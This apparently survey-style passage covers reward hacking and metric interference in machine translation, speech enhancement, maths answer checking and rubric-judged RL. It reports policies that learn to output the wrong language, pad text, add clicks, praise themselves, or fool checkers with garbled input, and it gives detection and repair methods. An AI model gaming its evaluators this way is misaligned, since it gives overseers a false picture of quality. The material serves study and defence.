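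Training on BLEURT did no such damage in translation into English, so a trial run in that direction would have been falsely reassuring about the other direction. Yan and colleagues prevented the collapse by combining BLEURT with a second metric, or by giving about half the training weight to ordinary imitation of reference translations. Scores on several other neural metrics then rose too, but no people rated the results.

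PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality, compares a processed recording with a clean one and predicts how listeners would rate it. In *The PESQetarian* (de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues, 2024), a noise-removal network trained to maximise PESQ raised the score from 1.97 for the noisy recordings to 3.82. Ten audio experts still rated its output below the noisy recordings, probably because it had added high-pitched artefacts. A network trained to minimise squared error scored only 2.78 but sounded best.

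The researchers trained another network to raise PESQ while distorting the sound as much as possible, and it added a loud click at the start of each recording. Even without a network, creating a click by replacing the first value in each noisy file with a large number, typically 666, raised PESQ to 3.46 but removed no noise. PESQ begins by matching the loudness of the two recordings, and the click disrupts that step. De Oliveira and colleagues fixed this weakness by using a measure of loudness that ignores extreme values. The repaired version's scores correlated at 0.973 with the original's, so an ordinary validation would hardly have distinguished the two. The repair did not address the high-pitched artefacts.

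### Quality estimation as a reward

In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2024), He, Wang and colleagues had a model write eight translations of each sentence, trained it on the one with the highest quality estimation (QE) score, and repeated the process. When they used COMET-QE as the reward, translation quality eventually fell in three of four settings.

One example is a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky. COMET-QE gave a correct English translation a score of 2.84. It gave 5.60 to the same translation followed by five invented rules for responsible drinking, and 4.58 to a translation into German. Such errors were rare for much of the training and then multiplied, because each round trained the model on the previous round's highest-scoring translations.

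The repair was to reject any translation that was in the wrong language or had an implausible length for its source. Professional translators then judged the repaired model better than or as good as the starting model in 92.5% of cases from English into Chinese and 87.3% in the other direction. Both figures come from a language pair with plenty of training data, whereas the unrepaired reward did the most harm where data was scarce.

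The best metric also depended on the language pair. COMET-QE-MQM had been a poor reranker in tests by Perrella and colleagues. As a reward, it was better than COMET-QE for language pairs with plenty of data, as measured by BLEURT. For the other pairs, it was slightly worse with one base model and clearly worse with the other.

### Training on MetricX alone

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) present WALAR in *Mending the Holes* as a method for improving translation into languages with few human translations. They chose MetricX-24 as the reward because it was the leading quality-estimation metric in WMT's 2024 study. Its scores run from −25 to 0, like negated MQM penalties. They trained a multilingual model, LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, with GRPO on 254,000 sentences covering 1,016 translation directions.

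With MetricX as the only reward, the share of translations in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%. MetricX, like BLEURT-QE, has no information about the requested language. One task was to translate an English sentence about the founder of the company Ring into Chinese. MetricX gave an English paraphrase −0.66, a smaller penalty than for one minor error. A Japanese translation got −3.59, and a Chinese translation with invented details about the founder's shop got −3.70.

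The paper also reports models that only repeated the source sentence. A much smaller model, with 500 million parameters, learned to write every translation twice. MetricX-24 can also take a reference, which comes after the translation in its input, and it apparently treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. The larger models did not learn to do this.

Liu and colleagues first added a language check, which gives −25 to any output in the wrong language. This solved the language problem but left the model adding content that was not in the source, so they also added a word-alignment score. A multilingual embedding model finds pairs of words in the source and the translation that match in meaning. If there are $A$ such pairs, $m$ source words and $n$ words in the translation, the score is

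$$r_{\text{align}} = \frac{2A}{m+n},$$

which falls if the translation omits something or adds something. The full reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong,}\\ \text{MetricX} + 20\,r_{\text{align}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a source and its translation have ten words each and nine matching pairs. The alignment score is 18/20, or 0.9. Adding ten invented words to the translation would lower the score to 18/30, or 0.6, and reduce the reward by 6 points, more than MQM deducts for a major error. A policy could still raise its alignment score by copying source words, so the method first masks passages that seem to be in another language.

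The table shows how each part of the reward affected translation from seven languages into many others. SpBLEU is a version of BLEU for multilingual comparison. xCOMET is a neural metric, used here with a reference, and any output in the wrong language gets the lowest score. The first two columns of figures cover all the outputs together.

| Reward | Wrong language | Mean length (reference: 62 tokens) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
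|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

With only the language check added, xCOMET rose by five points while spBLEU fell by more than three. A developer who relied on xCOMET would have kept this model, which padded its translations. Finding the weight of 20 also took tuning. In a separate comparison, raising the weight from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.9 to 19.7, but raising it to 25 lowered spBLEU to 16.7 and worsened the neural metrics.

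Gemini 3 Flash, judging with access to reference translations, gave the model an average score of 57.3 before training with the full reward and 67.0 after. Human raters also preferred the trained model more often than the starting one, by 42% to 24% from Azerbaijani into Portuguese and by 51% to 10% from English into Kannada. These human ratings are good evidence that the repaired reward improved translation, but they cover only two of more than 1,400 directions. They don't show how much the word alignment contributed, because the raters did not see translations from the model trained without it.

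Average spBLEU rose from 17.3 to 19.5 for LLaMAX, but only from 13.8 to 14.3 for Qwen3-8B and from 16.0 to 17.0 for TranslateGemma-4B. Part of LLaMAX's gain did not require reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning it on the best of 32 translations per sentence, chosen with the same reward, raised its spBLEU to 18.8.

### Answer checkers in mathematics

For mathematics problems, the reward usually depends on whether the policy's final answer matches a known correct one. Programs with hand-written rules do most of this checking. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that these programs almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 14% of right ones on average, such as "180 minutes" when the known answer is "3 hours".

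They therefore had a small language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, recheck every answer the rules had rejected. A policy trained with this combination averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for one trained with the rules alone.

Huang and colleagues then trained the small model to check answers. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But it worked less well as part of the reward than it had before this training. The policy learned to exploit it, and the best checkpoint of that run averaged only 55.6. They detected the problem by comparing the checker's rewards with GPT-4o's verdicts on the same answers.

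Precision on fixed data measures how often a checker wrongly accepts an answer, but not whether a policy can learn to make it accept wrong answers every time. In later tests, inputs such as empty characters and garbled text easily fooled checkers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Checkers that give only a verdict were much harder to fool, and a training run with one of them showed no reward hacking. A developer can easily add such inputs to the quick tests before training.

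### Judges that grade against a rubric

Open-ended questions have no single correct answer to match. Developers now often give each prompt a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have a language-model judge decide which ones an answer meets. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise, the usual reward for a rubric with only positive weights is

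$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models checked the results. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

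At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and measured what share the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge in medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%. Before training, false credits made up only 10% of GPT-4o-mini's medical judgments. This is a share of all those judgments rather than of newly credited criteria, but it is the figure a developer would have had when choosing the judge. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, crediting answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, left the required point implicit, or merely mentioned the right topic.

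A better judge could not make up for what the rubrics left out. In medicine, the panel of three models preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the starting model on 86% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were more complete than the starting model's (+1.07) but much less concise (−2.91) and less accurate (−0.85).

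About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. So adding material was usually the easiest way to earn more reward. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a likely but unproven explanation. They ran each setting only once, and no people compared the final answers.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes an easy partial fix. At each training step, it ignores a random subset of each rubric's criteria, typically 30–50%, and scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. This raised the scores a stronger judge gave by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. Ignoring criteria cannot add a missing penalty for padding or false claims, so the quality of the rubric still matters. *RubricArmor* (2026) shows that poor answers can get full reward under rubrics that a language model writes directly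 from the prompt.

### Warning signs and what they miss

The usual safeguard is a second evaluator that plays no part in the reward. It helps only if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. In the worst run by He and colleagues, much of the output was in the wrong language. BLEURT fell from 59.4 to 41.4, but COMET rose from 71.2 to 73.6. COMET had reference translations to compare with, but it is closely related to COMET-QE, the reward, and it did not detect the problem. BLEURT did, but it also scored the hotel review too highly. No metric is reliable in every case, so it is safer to use several of different types, including a simple one that counts shared words or characters.

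Some other metrics may still not reveal the problem. The speech network trained on PESQ did badly on three other quality measures, but a measure of intelligibility rose from 0.79 to 0.84. A fall in one metric also does not prove that anything is wrong. When Yan and colleagues trained an English–German model on COMET, BLEU fell by 15% while most other neural metrics rose and training stayed stable. The model may have learned to word its translations differently from the references.

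Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to make reward hacking easier to study. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit this bonus in six of eight runs. In three of those six, it began only after step 300, which is another reason to avoid short trial runs. Policies tended to discover a feature sooner if it was already associated with good answers early in training.

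In one run, the policy learned to praise its own answers. It scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. But it scored higher than the other policy on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers (10.5 compared with 8.5). The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences they had planted. A second language-model judge may therefore be a poor check on the first.

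Length and language are easy to monitor at every step, but the average length can mislead. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the model that padded its translations averaged 79 tokens. This was an improvement on the starting model's 83, and the padding showed only in comparison with the references' average of 62. Lengths should therefore be compared with those of reference translations, separately for each language. Counting how often the policy gives the same output to different inputs also helps. The two most common hotel reviews made up 36% of the outputs on a test set of 3,003 sentences, while the reference translations were practically all different. None of these checks would catch a policy whose answers flatter the judge but are of normal length.

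Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second evaluator. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how probable the policy finds those same answers without the rubric. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the signal is

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}.$$

This measure is usually negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. Within each of the four main runs, it correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, it stopped improving partway through training, while the reward kept rising to the end or nearly to the end. But it can't detect a fault in the rubric itself. With the strong judge in medicine, it improved until the last checkpoint, even though the panel preferred the starting model when judging without the rubric.

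Human spot checks catch the widest range of problems. A few minutes of listening would have revealed the speech network's problem, and anyone who reads German would have noticed what was wrong with the hotel reviews. But a small random sample can miss a problem that is just beginning. If 2% of outputs have a new flaw, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and it takes a sample of about 150 to reach 95%. Reading the outputs with the highest rewards is more efficient, because an exploit that raises the reward appears there first. The readers also need the right expertise and enough time, since a long medical answer with a few false claims can look more thorough than a short correct one.

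## Measuring a system that was built with the metric

A metric that was used to build a system is a poor choice for measuring the finished system. Its published agreement with humans comes mostly from systems whose outputs nobody had selected or trained to score well on it. That agreement can fail when outputs have been selected this way. As noted earlier, COMET scores rose after reranking with COMET-QE, while human ratings fell.

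### Direct and indirect interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, give metric interference a formal definition. A metric $M$ normally scores a system's translation $h(x)$ of a source $x$, often with the help of a reference $y_{\text{ref}}$. Under interference, the translation itself depends on a metric $M'$, so the score becomes

$$M\big(x,\;h(x;M'),\;y_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

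$M'$ can be the same metric as $M$ or one that tends to make the same mistakes. Interference is direct if $M'$ is used to choose among finished outputs, as in reranking and MBR decoding. It is indirect if $M'$ is used to filter the training data or supply a reward, since both affect the model's weights.

Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more than indirect interference, and their experiments support this for MBR decoding compared with filtering. They did not test using the metric as a reward. This counts as indirect interference, but the WALAR runs with MetricX alone showed that it can do far more damage than a filter.

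### Filtering and MBR decoding compared

For the filtering experiment, Pombal and colleagues selected 80,000 of 10 million sentence pairs in four ways: at random, or by best score on CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on each selection. The selections hardly overlapped, so the metrics were clearly measuring different things. These are the results for English–Chinese, scored with the same reference-free versions of xCOMET and MetricX that were used for filtering. Lower is better for MetricX.

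| Data selected by | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 59.71 | 24.36 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 62.73 | 26.57 |
| xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 59.05 | 26.13 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 61.87 | 24.04 |

On each of the three filtering metrics, the best-scoring model is the one trained on the data that metric selected. A team that used xCOMET for both filtering and evaluation would conclude that it had found the best filter, but on BLEURT the xCOMET-filtered model scores slightly below the one trained on random data.

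Pombal and colleagues present this as a general pattern, but their results for the other three language pairs fit it less well. The model trained on CometKiwi's selection has the best score in 26 of the 27 comparisons, including nearly all those that use xCOMET or MetricX. In German–English, the model trained on MetricX's own selection gets the worst score on the reference-based MetricX, behind the model trained on random data. A real difference in training data quality can therefore outweigh interference from a filter. The model trained on CometKiwi's selection also does well on BLEU and chrF, which makes it the most credible winner, though no people rated these translations.

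MBR decoding had a stronger effect. The researchers sampled 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised in translation, and used one metric at a time to choose among them. They compared the chosen translations with the model's greedy output, again for English–Chinese.

| Translation chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
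| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

MBR decoding with COMET raised the COMET score by more than a point and lowered BLEU by more than four. Choosing translations with either COMET or BLEURT slightly lowered the other's score, although the two metrics agreed in the other three language pairs. The falls in BLEU and chrF may reflect only a change in wording. But a developer with only this table could not tell whether using either neural metric had improved the translations.

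Language-model judges had the same problem. When Prometheus 2, an open judge model, chose among candidate Chinese–English translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the average COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

### Why a related metric is a weak check

The usual advice is to evaluate with a different metric from the one used in development. Pombal and colleagues tested this advice by looking at changes in the scores of individual translations. For a baseline improvement that did not involve optimizing a metric, they compared the greedy outputs of the 7-billion-parameter Tower model with those of its 70-billion-parameter version. COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of the change for more than 70% of sentences. When the improvement came from MBR decoding with COMET, agreement fell to about 63%, and roughly a third of the sentences gained on COMET while losing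 on chrF. COMET rose by almost 2 points on average even where chrF did not change. According to an earlier study's conversion table, a gain of that size between ordinary systems would mean that people prefer the new system about 95% of the time.

Choosing translations with BLEURT shifted COMET scores in the same way, but by less. Pombal and colleagues also found the distortion when they compared COMET with human scores on WMT's 2024 English–Chinese data.

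The normal-case formulas for selection show how much a second metric might exaggerate. Suppose that two metrics each have a correlation of $r$ with quality and of $\rho$ with each other, and that selecting by the first raises its average score by $g$ standard deviations. Quality then rises by $rg$ and the second metric by $\rho g$. In ordinary use, a rise of one standard deviation in quality raises the second metric by $r$, so a developer would infer a quality gain of $\rho g/r$. The exaggeration is

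$$\frac{\rho g/r}{r g} = \frac{\rho}{r^2}.$$

If the two metrics' errors are unrelated, $\rho$ equals $r^2$ and there is no exaggeration. The correlation between COMET and BLEURT was 0.75 on the English–Chinese test set. If each had a correlation of 0.5 with quality, BLEURT would show three times the true gain from selecting by COMET. COMET would show four times the true gain, so switching metrics would remove only a small part of the exaggeration.

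A low correlation between two metrics doesn't guarantee that one is a safe check on a system built with the other. On the same test set, COMET correlated more closely with chrF (0.67) than with CometKiwi (0.56), yet choosing outputs by COMET score raised CometKiwi and lowered chrF. CometKiwi doesn't use a reference, which lowers its correlation with COMET on ordinary outputs, but the two have similar architectures and training data. The correlation is less informative than how a metric was built and how its scores change when outputs are chosen with another metric.

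### Correcting the score with MINTADJUST

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which estimates what the interfering metric would have said about a translation if it had not helped to choose it. It needs no human ratings:

1. Collect translations of the test set from one or more systems that did not use the metric.
2. Score them with the interfering metric, here COMET, and with several others. The main experiment used chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
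3. Train a regression model to predict each translation's COMET score from its other scores. The researchers used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
4. Score the affected system's translations with the other metrics, and replace each COMET score with the model's prediction.

Suppose a translation chosen by COMET has a COMET score of 0.90, but ordinary translations with the same scores on four other metrics average 0.86 on COMET. MINTADJUST gives the chosen translation about 0.86. Its scores on the other metrics may also be inflated, as BLEURT scores were, but the researchers hoped that using several metrics would dilute the bias.

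They tested the method on WMT's 2024 data, which included an entry that chose its translations by MBR decoding with COMET. This entry, Tower-v2, came first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics but not with human raters. The system-level measure was soft pairwise accuracy. For systems $i$ and $j$, let $p^h_{ij}$ be the p-value of a test of whether humans prefer one to the other, and $p^m_{ij}$ the same for the metric. The pair earns

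$$1-\left|p^h_{ij}-p^m_{ij}\right|,$$

which rewards a metric for being about as confident as the humans, as well as for getting the order right. A metric that was always undecided, with a p-value of 0.5, would score at least 0.5. The table covers only comparisons that involve Tower-v2. The "strong rivals" are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Evaluator | Systems, all rivals | Systems, strong rivals | Segments, all rivals | Segments, strong rivals |
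|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 | 0.496 | 0.446 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 | 0.497 | 0.451 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 | 0.487 | 0.439 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 | 0.496 | 0.455 |

The correction makes almost no difference across all rivals and helps a little against the strong ones. The more useful result may be that replacing COMET with xCOMET or MetricX made the system ranking slightly worse, so the standard advice to switch metrics would have failed here.

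Another version of MINTADJUST, which used only reference-based metrics as inputs and training data from all the other systems, did better, with an accuracy of 0.866 over all rivals. But the researchers found this version by comparing 18 on the same test data, and restricting a simple average of metrics to reference-based ones also raised its accuracy, from 0.819 to 0.846. The experiment covers only one affected entry and one interfering metric, so MINTADJUST is best used as a second check that takes few resources.

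Using chrF instead would not have solved the problem either. Against the strong rivals, chrF scored 0.999 for English–Icelandic, where COMET scored 0.502, but only 0.019 for English–Czech, where COMET scored 0.996.

### The WMT25 rankings

WMT's 2025 translation task is a larger test because the organisers published an automatic ranking first and a human one later. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) combined five evaluators for most language pairs: MetricX, xCOMET, CometKiwi, and two language-model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, both using the GEMBA-ESA prompt. They warned that the ranking might favour systems that rerank their outputs, and that some teams had used GEMBA-ESA as a reward.

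Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system from Tencent, came first in every human-evaluated language pair except English–Bhojpuri. According to its developers, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, they trained it with GRPO and the reward

$$R = 0.2\,\text{BLEU} + 0.4\,\text{xCOMET} + 0.4\,\text{DeepSeek},$$

where the last term is a score from the language model DeepSeek-V3. They then had the system write five candidates for each source and used the same reward to train a second model that selects or combines them. Automatic metrics had also determined how much weight each example got in earlier fine-tuning.

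The automatic ranking therefore included metrics closely related to those that made up 80% of the reward. It used a smaller version of the xCOMET model in the reward, and its judges used a GEMBA prompt, as DeepSeek-V3 had in training. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless took the judges' high scores as a sign that the translations "align well with human preferences".

In the human evaluation, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general-purpose model, was the best or joint best machine system in 14 of 16 language pairs, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. The table compares it with Shy-hunyuan-MT and Marco-MT-Algharb (listed in the results as Algharb). The brackets show the range of ranks each system could hold given the statistical uncertainty, with the human translation included in the ranking.

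| From English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Algharb | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean (MQM, 0 is perfect) | −2.5 (1–3) | −4.4 (5–12) | −2.7 (1–3) |
| Chinese | 88.2 (2–4) | 88.4 (1) | 83.8 (6–11) |
| Ukrainian | 88.4 (4–5) | 90.0 (1–3) | 90.3 (1–3) |
| Russian | 80.2 (2) | 73.3 (5–8) | 83.4 (1) |
| Japanese | 79.9 (8–12) | 85.7 (2–6) | 85.8 (2–4) |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 (11–16) | 3.2 (11–16) | 60.6 (4) |

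Shy-hunyuan-MT was a good system, but the automatic ranking placed it too high. In English–Korean, it shared the top group with Gemini and the human translation, and it was the best small open system in 10 language pairs. In a separate check of 40 Serbian documents, a translation researcher found 15 error-free passages, of which seven were by Gemini, five by Shy-hunyuan-MT and three by the human translators. But in Japanese, human raters placed it eighth at best, despite its first place in the automatic ranking, and in Icelandic it scored 63.2 to Gemini's 77.6.

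Kocmi and colleagues say only that the gap "may be due to" the choice of rewards. That caution is fair, since nobody has compared Shy-hunyuan-MT with a version trained without those rewards. The English–Maasai results give a reason to doubt the explanation. The organisers ranked those systems with chrF++ alone, because nobody had established that the neural metrics work for Maasai. Shy-hunyuan-MT still ranked first on chrF++, but human raters gave it 4.8 and Gemini 9.8. Neither xCOMET nor a judge can have inflated the chrF++ ranking, although BLEU, which is similar to chrF++, was a small part of the reward. The human translation scored only 9.6, so this language pair may not be typical.

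### What happened in Egyptian Arabic

The largest gap was in English–Egyptian Arabic, where Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first of 37 systems in the automatic evaluation but scored 3.2 out of 100 with human raters. The raters' scores had a correlation of 0.96 on the segments they all scored, so one harsh rater cannot explain the result. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task asked for the Egyptian variety. Quality-estimation metrics often fail to detect output in the wrong language, and they are even less likely to detect the wrong variety.

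The five evaluators did not agree about this system. In the preliminary ranking, all three trained metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, while both judges put it below. The organisers rescaled each evaluator's scores with the formula

$$z = \frac{\text{score}-\text{median}}{\text{highest score}-\text{25th percentile}}$$

and averaged the results. On this scale, Shy-hunyuan-MT led Gemini by 0.45 to 0.80 on the trained metrics and trailed by 0.15 and 0.33 on the judges, so the average hid a useful warning. The judges were not reliable either. Their prompt named the target language, and they still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT about 75 out of 100.

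Systems with no known link to the metrics failed in the same way. An anonymous online translation service scored 1.7 with human raters, yet the automatic ranking put it above Command A, which scored 74.0. So the evaluators failed to detect the wrong variety of Arabic even when nobody had trained a system to exploit that weakness. Interference alone therefore can't explain the 3.2.

Optimisation may have made the problem worse. Command A offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because its developer, Cohere, also entered a version tuned for the task with preference training and MBR decoding. People rated both versions in eight language pairs. The tuned version had the better automatic ranking in all eight, but people rated it clearly better in only three, including English–Czech (82.6 against 76.4), and about the same in three. It was slightly but clearly worse in Czech–German,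 and in Egyptian Arabic its score fell from 74.0 to 34.6. Cohere also changed the training data, so optimisation may not explain the whole drop.

Using metrics in development does not always inflate a system's ranking. Kocmi and colleagues list preference tuning, MBR decoding and quality estimation among Algharb's methods. Algharb came fourth in the automatic ranking for English–Chinese, but human raters placed it first, although its lead over Shy-hunyuan-MT was tiny and raters agreed poorly on this language pair (0.23). In Ukrainian it shared first place with Gemini. Algharb's developers may have avoided the evaluators in the automatic ranking or used them less aggressively, but the organisers' summary does not name the metrics they used.

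Interference can also determine which systems people evaluate. In 2025, WMT used the automatic ranking to choose which systems, usually 18 per language pair, went on to human evaluation, and that ranking remained the official result for the rest. WMT again planned a human evaluation for 2026, and the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the resulting paper as "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

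### A procedure for the final comparison

Before building anything, a developer should start a record of every use of a metric, including in data filtering, checkpoint selection, reranking and rewards. The record should name the exact version of each metric so that related metrics are easy to spot. Some uses are easy to miss. WMT's organisers supplied CometKiwi scores with the 2025 training data, so a team could filter with CometKiwi without running it. A model trained on another system's translations may also inherit the effects of any metric used to build that system.

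The next step is to set aside an evaluator that plays no part in development. Pombal and colleagues suggest that organisers of shared tasks could reserve some metrics for development and others for evaluation, but they warn that a clean split is rare because so many metrics are related. A team that trains with xCOMET, for example, should not hold out COMET or CometKiwi. It would do better to use a word- or character-matching metric and a judge from an unrelated model family, and to check separately that the output is in the right language and variety. The developer can test the held-out evaluator by using the development metric to rerank candidate outputs for a few hundred inputs. If both scores jump while people see no improvement, the evaluator is too closely related to the development metric to be useful.

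It also helps to look at each evaluator's scores separately before averaging them. For 24% of the translated paragraphs in the WMT25 data, at least two metrics gave the translation ranks that differed by 60% or more of the ranking's length. These paragraphs are good to read when looking for faults, but the final comparison needs a random sample, because paragraphs chosen for disagreement would not represent the system's usual quality.

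Human ratings should decide that comparison. Raters should compare the new system's output with that of the version from before the metric was used, without knowing which is which, and also with any competitor's. The comparison with the earlier version is missing for Shy-hunyuan-MT, and it would show directly whether the metric helped. The rating time is manageable. At WMT25's annotation speeds, rating one system on about 200 passages, twice each, took between 2.5 hours for English–Ukrainian and 12 hours for English–Italian.

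The raters also need clear instructions on anything the metrics may have missed. Serbian uses both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets, and the 2025 task required Cyrillic. Some raters marked every word of a Latin-script translation as an error, and their scores for such passages ranged from 10 to 90. A developer should decide in advance how much the wrong script or variety matters to users, and tell the raters.
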